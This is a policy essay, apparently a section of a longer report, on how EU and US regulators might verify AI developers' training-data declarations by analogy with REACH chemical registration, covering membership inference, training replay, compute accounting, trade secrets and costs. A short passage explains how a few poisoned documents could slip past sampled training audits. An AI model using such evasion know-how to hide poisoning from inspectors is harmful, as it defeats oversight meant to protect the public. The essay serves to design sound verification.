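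Roswall justified the decision by saying that companies needed legal certainty. Chemical manufacturers in Europe were facing high energy costs and foreign competition, and their associations welcomed the decision. Civil society groups opposed it. According to Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended*, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory had counted 93 Commission meetings with industry and 14 with civil society.

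The Commission now plans to amend only the technical annexes, which requires the member states' approval but not a full vote in Parliament. It can use this route to demand more data on low-volume substances or to make safety data sheets digital. It is unlikely to make companies register polymers this way, so the exemption for plastics will probably last for some years. The route also seems unsuited to giving ECHA stronger powers to revoke registrations, because that would probably require changing the main text.

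EU ministers approved a law on chemicals on 19 November 2026, but it does not revive the revision. The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) describes simpler rules for labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers.

The history of REACH suggests that starting with a light AI registry and adding proper verification later is risky. Nineteen years after REACH came into force, the EU still hasn't made the compliance improvements that the Commission planned in 2020. Once an industry has adjusted to the weaker version of a rule, it can argue with some justification that changing the rule would be disruptive.

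### Looking for training data in a finished model

An inspector who doubts the label on a drum of solvent can send a sample to a laboratory, which repeats the analysis described in the dossier and compares the results. If the drum contains 5 per cent benzene and the dossier gives 1 per cent, the inspector has grounds for enforcement action.

No known method can recover a list of training documents from a model's parameters, because training spreads the influence of trillions of tokens across billions of numbers. Models sometimes reproduce long passages word for word, which is strong evidence that those passages were in the training data. But this doesn't show which source the developer took them from, since a popular novel, for example, appears on many websites.

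The usual way to test whether a model was trained on a particular text is membership inference. The tester gives the model a passage and measures how well it predicts each token from the ones before it. Models tend to predict text they trained on a little better than text they haven't seen. If the prediction error falls below a chosen level, the tester concludes that the passage was in the training data.

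Some passages, such as a standard software licence, are easy to predict and will score well whether or not the model saw the copy being tested. Stronger versions of the test correct for this by comparing the score with those of other models trained without the passage, but training those models is expensive.

Duan, Suri and colleagues tried several such tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). In most settings the tests barely did better than guessing. The models had seen each document only about once among a huge number of others, so a single document left little trace. Duan and colleagues also explained that some earlier results had looked much better because researchers had compared old texts from the training data with newer texts outside it, so the tests were partly detecting the date.

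Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues later succeeded in making the stronger kind of test work on language models by training many comparison models, as they report in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). In realistic conditions, the test still scored below 0.7 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

Suppose a test flags 20 per cent of the documents a model trained on and 10 per cent of those it didn't, which is about that standard. A regulator runs it on 10,000 documents, of which 1,000 were really in the training data:

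- Correct flags: 20 per cent of 1,000 = 200
- False flags: 10 per cent of 9,000 = 900

More than four out of five accusations would be wrong. The test would also miss 800 of the 1,000 documents, so a clean result would prove very little.

The same weak test works much better on a whole collection. If a publisher's 10,000 articles were all in the training data, the test would flag about 2,000, compared with about 1,000 if none were. If the articles are reasonably independent, chance would normally change either figure by only a few dozen. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) combined several weak tests in roughly this way and could detect whether sections of a large public dataset had been used. But the method needs similar articles that the model certainly did not see, or the tester repeats the mistake about dates.

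*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that most evidence that a model was trained on particular data is weak, because the tester's comparison data can't establish how often the method would wrongly flag a developer. A website owner can instead prepare a test in advance by generating a million random strings, putting one of them on its pages, and later checking whether the model predicts that string better than the others. If the developer never used the pages, that string has only a one-in-a-million chance of ranking first. A regulator could hide such strings in kinds of material that developers say they exclude. However, the strings might have to be repeated many times to have a detectable effect on the model, and a developer's filters could remove them as duplicates or gibberish.

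All these methods can catch an omission if the regulator already suspects what is missing, but none can confirm that a list is complete. Anthropic's California disclosure leaves out its purchase and scanning of printed books. This became widely known through a copyright lawsuit in which the company had to produce its records, not through testing of the model.

### Repeating part of the training

If a regulator can't recover the training data from the finished model, it can ask the developer to prove how the model was trained. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method for this called "proof of training data".

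Developers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training in case something goes wrong. For the proof, the developer keeps the checkpoints along with the code, the settings and the data in the order the model processed it. The developer also sets the random starting values by a procedure it can't manipulate, so that it can't secretly begin with a model it has already trained.

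The inspector chooses a stretch of training between two checkpoints, loads the earlier one, trains it on the declared data and compares the result with the later one. If the developer has lied about that stretch, the two shouldn't match. The inspector has to allow for some mismatch even when the developer is honest, because chips that share a calculation don't always add the numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding errors.

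Choi and colleagues also devised a check that takes less compute, because the inspector runs the model without training it. A model predicts text especially well just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. The inspector can therefore measure whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data the developer says was used just before that checkpoint was saved. In experiments with small language models, their methods detected all the known ways of faking a training record, along with some new ones.

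How much an inspector catches depends on how much of the record is false. If a share f of the stretches is false and the inspector repeats k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false stretch is about

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a developer has divided its training into 1,000 stretches and the inspector repeats 50, the inspector redoes 5 per cent of the work. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that would cost about $7 million at the prices used earlier.

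| False stretches out of 1,000 | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 100 | More than 99% |

This would stop a developer from hiding a tenth of its training data, but it would probably miss a small amount of dangerous material. The 250 documents in the data-poisoning experiment would fit into one stretch, so somebody who deliberately put them there would have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding detection.

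A proof of this kind also shows only that certain files produced certain parameters, not where the files came from. A developer could have another model paraphrase a pirated library and declare the result as synthetic text, and every stretch of training would still pass the check. The inspector would therefore also have to look at contracts, crawler logs and invoices. For reinforcement learning, the developer would have to keep the model's attempts and their scores, and the inspector might have to regenerate some of the attempts to confirm that the model produced them.

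Checking a declaration depends mostly on records kept from the first day. A regulator can't inspect checkpoints that a developer has deleted. A law that required only record-keeping, and left the methods of inspection to be settled later, would at least preserve the evidence.

### Chips and electricity

A regulator can check compute more easily than data, because computing on this scale needs expensive equipment that other companies sell, house and supply with power. Suppose a developer has 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips in one data centre and runs them for 80 days, or 1,920 hours, at 40 per cent of their maximum speed:

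16,000 × 1,920 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the developer declares that it spent those 80 days on a model of 10²⁴ FLOP, it has accounted for less than two days of the chips' time. The inspector can then ask how the chips were used for the rest of the time, and the developer may have a good explanation, such as experiments or serving customers. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would need about 11 megawatts, and the electricity company will have a record of that. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has invoices.

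These records put a ceiling on a company's total computing but don't show how much went into a given model. Measuring that requires internal logs. A dishonest developer can falsify the logs, but it then has to keep them consistent with its chip purchases, its power bills and the declared training runs of all its other models. Dean and Larsen's estimate that auditors could hold the error to about 6 per cent depends on such cross-checks. Outsiders without the logs make far larger errors, as the guesses about Claude's training compute showed.

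A more ambitious design would store the record on the chips used for training. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model parameters in their memory. An inspector would later pick some chips and ask the developer to show which declared training run each fingerprint came from. An undeclared run on many chips would be hard to hide, because any of them might hold a fingerprint from it. Chipmakers would have to cooperate, and governments would have to track where the chips go. Otherwise, a developer could train on unregistered chips.

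Hardware records can't reveal small changes to a model. The $20 fine-tuning run on insecure code would take about ten hours on a single H100, which no electricity meter will show. A regulator has to test the model to detect modifications like this.

### Thirty-six people

How much the AI Office can use its new powers depends on its staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before the powers took effect.

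ECHA has several hundred employees but tens of thousands of registrations, whereas the unit's 36 staff would deal with only the limited number of companies that train the largest models. If an audit took three people two months, the unit could in principle do about 70 a year, enough to cover the most powerful models sold in Europe several times over if it did nothing else. In practice, it also has to assess models' dangerous capabilities and deal with incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. An audit that involved repeating millions of dollars' worth of training would need a budget for chips as well as staff.

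The Office could begin with the equivalent of ECHA's completeness check, which takes little effort. Software can confirm that a developer has filled in every field and that the parameters, tokens and compute are consistent, and it can flag cases where two developers describe the same public dataset differently. The German study suggests that this check is not enough on its own, since every dossier that fell short in the study had already been accepted as a registration.

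### Inspectors on the premises

Since October 2026, some outside assessors have been working inside AI companies, where the records are. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have much the same access as its own employees. It compares them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot block their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

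An assessor with that kind of access could check more than any test on a finished model can. It could compare a declaration with crawler logs, purchase contracts and the list of files used in a training run. It could choose stretches of training at random and watch the developer repeat them on its own machines, so the data would not have to leave the developer's premises. It could also talk to the engineers, who may mention a dataset that nobody had thought to write down.

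Unlike bank examiners, METR and the other assessors work at the companies' invitation, under agreements that cover safety in general and not the accuracy of a legal filing. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, who work for an authority that can act on what they find. An assessor that hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. A regulator could reduce this problem by appointing the assessors itself and charging the developers for them.

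Chemicals law has long provided for inspecting studies at the laboratories that carry them out. New toxicity studies for REACH must follow "good laboratory practice", a set of rules for how a laboratory plans its work and keeps its records. The United States introduced such rules in the late 1970s, after investigators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, a large contract laboratory, had fabricated results. Laboratories must keep their raw data, and national inspectors visit to compare the data with the finished reports. ECHA can therefore usually accept that a study took place as described and spend its time on whether the study was adequate. A similar standard for training records would suit AI quite well, and the AI Office could benefit from it without inspecting every model.

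Inspectors can check a declaration at its source only if they have access to the site. REACH inspectors can visit a factory in Rotterdam but not one outside the EU, and imports have been among the law's weakest points. A developer that trains its models outside Europe and has no staff in Europe could also refuse a visit. The AI Office would then have to compare the developer's file with whatever it could learn by testing the model, and it could take the model off the European market if the two didn't agree.

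## Trade secrets, costs and who bears them

The sixth premise is that developers can bear both the expense of a declaration and the loss of secrecy. Inspectors who can read a developer's crawler logs and purchase contracts see information its competitors would like to have. Chemical companies had similar worries about REACH, which has rules on what ECHA may publish and on how companies share the expense of studies.

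### What ECHA publishes and what it keeps

REACH sorts the information ECHA holds into three groups (Articles 118 and 119). The last column of the table shows how an AI registry might do the same.

| What ECHA does with it | Chemicals | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes it free of charge | Hazard classification, results of toxicity studies, guidance on safe use | Results of safety tests, guidance on safe use |
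| Publishes it unless the company justifies secrecy | Total tonnage band, summaries of the studies, dangerous impurities that affect the classification | Compute band, how the developer ran its tests, hazardous subjects in the training data |
| Normally keeps it secret | Full composition of a mixture, exact tonnage, precise use, names of customers | Share of each dataset, exact token count, filter settings, names of data vendors |

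To keep information in the middle group secret, a company has to explain when it files how publication could harm its business. ECHA charges for the request and can reject it. ECHA may disclose even the last group when urgent action is essential to protect health or the environment.

None of this limits what ECHA sees. If a single company registers a solvent at 640 tonnes a year, ECHA has the exact figure but publishes only the range "100 to 1,000 tonnes".

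Under REACH, the public learns what a chemical does but not the recipes it goes into. AI transparency law has roughly the opposite emphasis. California's AB 2013 and the EU's public training summary both cover training data, while most test results are public only if the developer chooses to release them. Under a rule modelled on REACH, the public would learn more about what a model can do and less about its data. The rule would need some exceptions, since a detailed account of which model gives the best help with a cyber-attack could help an attacker.

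### Why developers guard their data

When the AI company xAI asked a court to block AB 2013, it claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. Its filing, *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), gives the example of a model for legal work. Every developer will think of the courts' own websites, but one that also uses a less obvious source, such as the legal site Justia, may get a better model. Once rivals learn of the source, they can use it too.

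Choosing data well appears to be valuable. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data improved training efficiency more than better models did. But most of that value probably lies in which data a developer selects and in what proportions, so disclosing the use of Common Crawl reveals almost nothing. The case for keeping dataset size secret is weaker still, since Meta published the token count for Llama 3.1.

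Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a high-level summary would expose much. A developer can state that it filters its data without revealing how, and AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose how they divide datasets between pretraining and post-training.

Developers also fear that naming a source will invite a lawsuit. Anthropic settled one over books for $1.5 billion. Vague disclosure offers only limited protection. xAI had published only broad categories of data, but in November 2026 two publishers and a group of authors sued, alleging that Grok's makers trained it on pirated books (Law360, *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*).

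A regulator has less reason to respect secrecy meant to avoid lawsuits than secrecy meant to protect trade secrets. Trade secret law protects the work a company put into finding good data, whereas a company that hides its sources to avoid being sued may be hiding an infringement. Still, some developers will worry about lawsuits they would eventually win, because even a successful defence is expensive.

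### What a regulator needs and what a novelist needs

Rights holders want developers' sources published so that they can demand payment or sue. A confidential filing doesn't help them unless the regulator is allowed to tell them that it lists their work.

A safety regulator can work from a confidential file. It needs to know which hazardous subjects the developer removed from the training data and how, which models produced the synthetic data, what happened in reinforcement learning, and how much compute the developer used. A list of ten million book titles would not provide any of this information. The list would help a novelist check whether her books were used, but she has no use for the compute figure.

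California's summaries fall between the two. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), an illustrator might learn a dataset's name and collection dates from them and use these as leads.

A yes-or-no lookup service, which Shen and colleagues' novelist would need, suits copyright owners better. A competitor could reconstruct the whole list by submitting millions of titles, so the service would have to limit people to works they can show they own. Courts have already allowed something similar in lawsuits, letting the other side's lawyers see training data under strict confidentiality. But an author has to sue first, and needs some reason to believe that the developer used the book.

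A single filing that serves both safety regulation and copyright enforcement will probably serve neither well. A developer that expects copyright lawyers to see its safety filing will describe its data to the regulator as vaguely as it now does to the public. A safety registry should therefore promise not to share its files for copyright claims, and legislators who want to help authors should do so through a separate duty.

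Supporters of AB 2013 believe that publication also improves safety. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Without disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed that data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that the group and several AI researchers told the court that undisclosed data can also hide illegal material and "benchmark contamination", where test questions in the training data make a model look better than it is.

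Outside scrutiny is valuable, but a high-level summary won't reveal whether a virology filter worked. Outside researchers would learn more if the regulator let some of them read the confidential file under a duty of secrecy.

### xAI against California

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, and published a short summary of its data the next day. It argued that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case.

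On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal accepted in addressing the property claim that information about datasets could in principle be a trade secret. But xAI had conceded that many companies' data overlap, and had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him on the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

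xAI could fix that part of its case by describing real secrets to the judge in a sealed document. The vagueness claim looks harder to rescue. xAI complained that the law does not define "dataset", but Bernal noted that the company used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

The speech claim came closest to succeeding. When an American law compels a company to publish something, its chances in court depend on which of three tests the judge applies, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain:

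| Test | What the government has to show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law rarely survives |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | It can go either way |
| The most lenient test | The required statement is factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | Most laws survive |

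Bernal thought strict scrutiny was the starting point for a law that makes companies address the public directly. But he applied the intermediate test because the summaries help customers compare products, which probably makes them commercial speech. He hesitated to use the lenient test because the Supreme Court has mostly confined it to misleading advertising. He found that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning this claim later, once the court knows more about whether California asked for more than it needed.

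xAI appealed. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argues that "consumer curiosity" is not a good enough reason to compel speech. The appeals court for the western states heard the case on 18 November 2026, and one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November. The original case is on hold until the appeals court rules, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

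Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could endanger other laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, though campaigners interviewed for the article think this unlikely. A confidential registry would probably be safer than any of these laws, because Bernal's reasons for starting from strict scrutiny concerned statements to the public, which he distinguished from reports to the government.

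### Pesticides, raisins and cigarettes

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 U.S. Supreme Court case, is probably the closest American precedent for a REACH-style filing, and both sides of the property argument have to address it. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides. Amendments that Congress passed in 1978 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to use one company's data when considering a later company's application, and to disclose safety data to the public. Monsanto argued that this took its property.

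The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. Whether the government had taken them depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it filed the data:

| When Monsanto filed | What the law provided at the time | Was it a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise to keep safety data secret | No |
| From then until 30 September 1978 | A guarantee of secrecy for data the company marked as trade secrets | Possibly, in which case the government owed compensation |
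| After 30 September 1978 | Use and disclosure on terms set out in the law | No |

A company in the last row knew the terms when it chose to hand over its data in return for the right to sell a pesticide. Those terms only had to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Monsanto also complained that its competitors benefited most. The Court replied that Congress could reasonably want to avoid duplicate research and bring products to market sooner.

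xAI relies on *Monsanto* for the principle that trade secrets are property and that secrecy is the essence of their value. California can rely on the last row of the table. Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out in 2025, after the governor had signed AB 2013, so xAI released them knowing what the law would require.

Grok-1 is a harder case because xAI released it in November 2023, two months before a legislator introduced AB 2013, which covers models released since January 2022. xAI argues that ordinary trade secret law led it to expect secrecy. In *Monsanto*, however, the Court held that a general law against officials leaking secrets was not a promise of confidentiality. Hattingh thinks California's position is weaker for these older models, because a company can no longer choose not to release them. He knows of no case in which anyone has won with xAI's boldest argument, that forced disclosure of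 a trade secret is automatically a taking.

Two later cases limit how far a regulator can rely on *Monsanto*. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to raisins. The Court reasoned that permission to sell ordinary produce was not a special benefit that the government could trade for a grower's property, and stressed that *Monsanto* concerned hazardous substances and information about their hazards. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), which xAI cites, a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them. Although cigarettes are hazardous, the court wanted stronger evidence that publishing the ingredients would improve public health.

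On these precedents, American regulators have a fairly strong legal position when they require hazard information as a condition of sale, and a weaker one when they publish a recipe. A confidential declaration with publication rules like REACH's would avoid most of the difficulty. xAI complains that AB 2013 gives it no way to mark anything as confidential, and contrasts it with laws under which officials weigh the public need for disclosure case by case. The American cases don't bind the EU, where REACH has had publication rules from the start.

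### Paying for a study once

Companies that file hazard studies jointly have to share the cost. Under Article 30 of REACH, they must make every effort to divide it in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way. If they can't agree, they pay equal shares. A company pays only for the studies that its own tonnage band requires.

If six companies split the €300,000 cost of a study equally, each pays €50,000. If a seventh then registers the substance, it pays an equal share of about €42,900, and each of the original six gets back about €7,100. Twelve years after a company submits a study to ECHA, others can use it to register without paying. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* had a similar system. It gave companies ten years of exclusive use of their data on new ingredients, and required later applicants to pay for using most other data until 15 years after it was filed. If the companies couldn't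 agree on a price, they went to binding arbitration.

REACH also lets companies limit what their competitors learn about them. A company can negotiate through a third party that conceals its identity. It can also file some of its data separately if sharing would be disproportionately expensive or would reveal commercially sensitive information, but it has to explain why.

An AI registry could divide the cost of describing a public dataset in the same way. If a thorough description of a Common Crawl snapshot, including a search for hazardous material, cost €200,000 and 40 developers used the snapshot, each would pay €5,000. The non-profit that runs the archive gives its data away and shouldn't have to pay, so the first developer to file would commission the work and collect from later ones.

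The savings would be much smaller than for chemicals, because the most expensive work can't be shared. A toxicity study of acetone is valid for everyone who makes acetone, but tests of one AI model are not valid for another, even if both were trained on the same data. Each developer would still have to pay for its own tests.

Companies with secret data mixtures would save the least. The joint description would cover the raw archive, which anyone can already download, but not a developer's filters, the proportions in which it mixed its sources, its users' conversations or its reinforcement-learning environments. Those items make up most of a long declaration. Joining the group would also reveal that the developer uses the dataset. That matters little for Common Crawl but a good deal for an obscure collection whose three users want to hide their use of it from one another. Small developers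 and universities that train mainly on public data would benefit most and are also least able to pay for paperwork.

### What registration costs

Before the EU adopted REACH, the European Commission predicted in a 2003 impact assessment that testing and registration would cost the chemical industry €2.3 billion over 11 years. Including indirect costs to companies that use chemicals, it predicted a total of €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion. A later study for the Commission, which relied largely on a survey of companies, estimated that meeting the first deadline alone cost about €2.1 billion. That deadline covered the highest-volume chemicals, which required the most expensive studies, but the forecast was evidently too low. Such surveys are biased upward, because companies that dislike a law have a reason to report high costs and may include work they would have done anyway.

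ECHA's fees are a small part of the cost of registration. Under the scale the EU set in 2015, a large company in a joint registration paid €1,304 for the lowest tonnage band and €25,274 for the highest. The smallest firms got 95 per cent off, which brought the lowest fee down to €65.

The discount doesn't apply to a firm's share of the studies. If that share is €15,000, a firm making 1.5 tonnes a year pays €10,000 per tonne of yearly output, while one making 9 tonnes pays less than €1,700. Some small producers will find it cheaper to drop the substance or stay below one tonne. The Commission's first review of REACH, in 2013, acknowledged that the burden fell disproportionately on smaller firms, and the EU increased their discounts that year.

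The benefits are much harder to measure. For its 2003 estimate, the Commission assumed that chemicals cause about 1 per cent of all disease in the EU and that REACH would prevent a tenth of that. It equated this with 4,500 fewer cancer deaths a year, and valued each at €1 million. If the benefits begin after ten years, last for twenty and lose 3 per cent of their value for every year of delay, the calculation is roughly:

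€4.5 billion × 14.9 ÷ 1.34 ≈ €50 billion

The factor of 14.9 is the value of twenty yearly payments at that discount rate, and dividing by 1.34 allows for the ten-year wait. The Commission presented its €50 billion as an illustration, and it depends almost entirely on assuming that REACH would prevent a tenth of the disease. If the true share were a hundredth, the benefit would be €5 billion, about the same as the highest estimate of the costs. In its 2018 review, the Commission used a figure of about €100 billion over 25 to 30 years. Neither figure is based on a count of illnesses that REACH has prevented. A dossier protects nobody until a company or a government acts on it, so it is hard to separate the benefits of registration from those of the restrictions that follow.

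There seem to be no comparable estimates of what society would gain from AI declarations, and few of what they would cost. The best-known figures come from a 2021 study for the Commission led by CEPS, a think tank in Brussels. It covered the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, it estimated that the requirements on training data would cost €2,763 and documentation €4,390, together about 4 per cent of the development cost. The researchers calculated these figures from assumed hours and wages, before anyone had complied with the law, and did not study large general-purpose models. xAI told the court that complying with AB 2013 would take substantial time and money, but its motion gives no amount.

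The table roughly estimates the costs for larger models. It uses the computing prices given earlier and assumes $500,000 a year for each specialist at a large company and $120,000 for each employee at a small one.

| Training run | Computing cost | Work on the declaration | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million | Ten specialists for six months, $2.5 million | 1.8% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | Two specialists for three months, $250,000 | 1.8% |
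| 10²³ FLOP | $140,000 | One employee for two months, $20,000 | 14% |

The largest developers could easily afford even a long declaration, especially as the AI Act already requires them to write most of it. The same form would be a serious expense for a start-up near the bottom of the table. This is an argument for a short form for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, much as REACH requires less from companies in its lower tonnage bands.

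### Producers outside the EU

REACH requires importers to register substances, so a foreign manufacturer may have to reveal trade secrets to its customers. A Japanese paint company that sells through ten European importers would have to tell each of them what is in its paint. If it appoints an "only representative" in the EU instead, it has to share the composition with just one firm of its choice. The representative keeps records of the quantities the importers bring in and the customers they sell to. It must also know enough about handling chemicals to do the job, so a mailing address alone isn't enough.

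Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks that the developer has written its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and provides it to the AI Office on request. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must resign and tell the Office why. This gives the AI Office access to an American or Chinese developer's documentation, but not to the training records needed to check it.

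The developer remains responsible for the declaration. REACH makes customers responsible when they import a chemical, but that makes less sense for AI because a European company that buys access to a model cannot find out what went into it. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the company counts as the model's provider. It then has to produce the documentation itself, which it may be unable to do without the developer's help.

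Most open-source developers don't need an EU representative unless their model has systemic risk. A hospital in Lyon can download such a model from a developer in Shenzhen with nobody in Europe to answer questions about it. If the model were a chemical, REACH would treat the hospital as an importer and make it register once it brought in a tonne a year. Applied to AI, that rule would produce thousands of declarations from people who know nothing about the training data. It would be more practical to ask the websites that host these models to display the developer's own declaration and clearly mark the models that don't have one.
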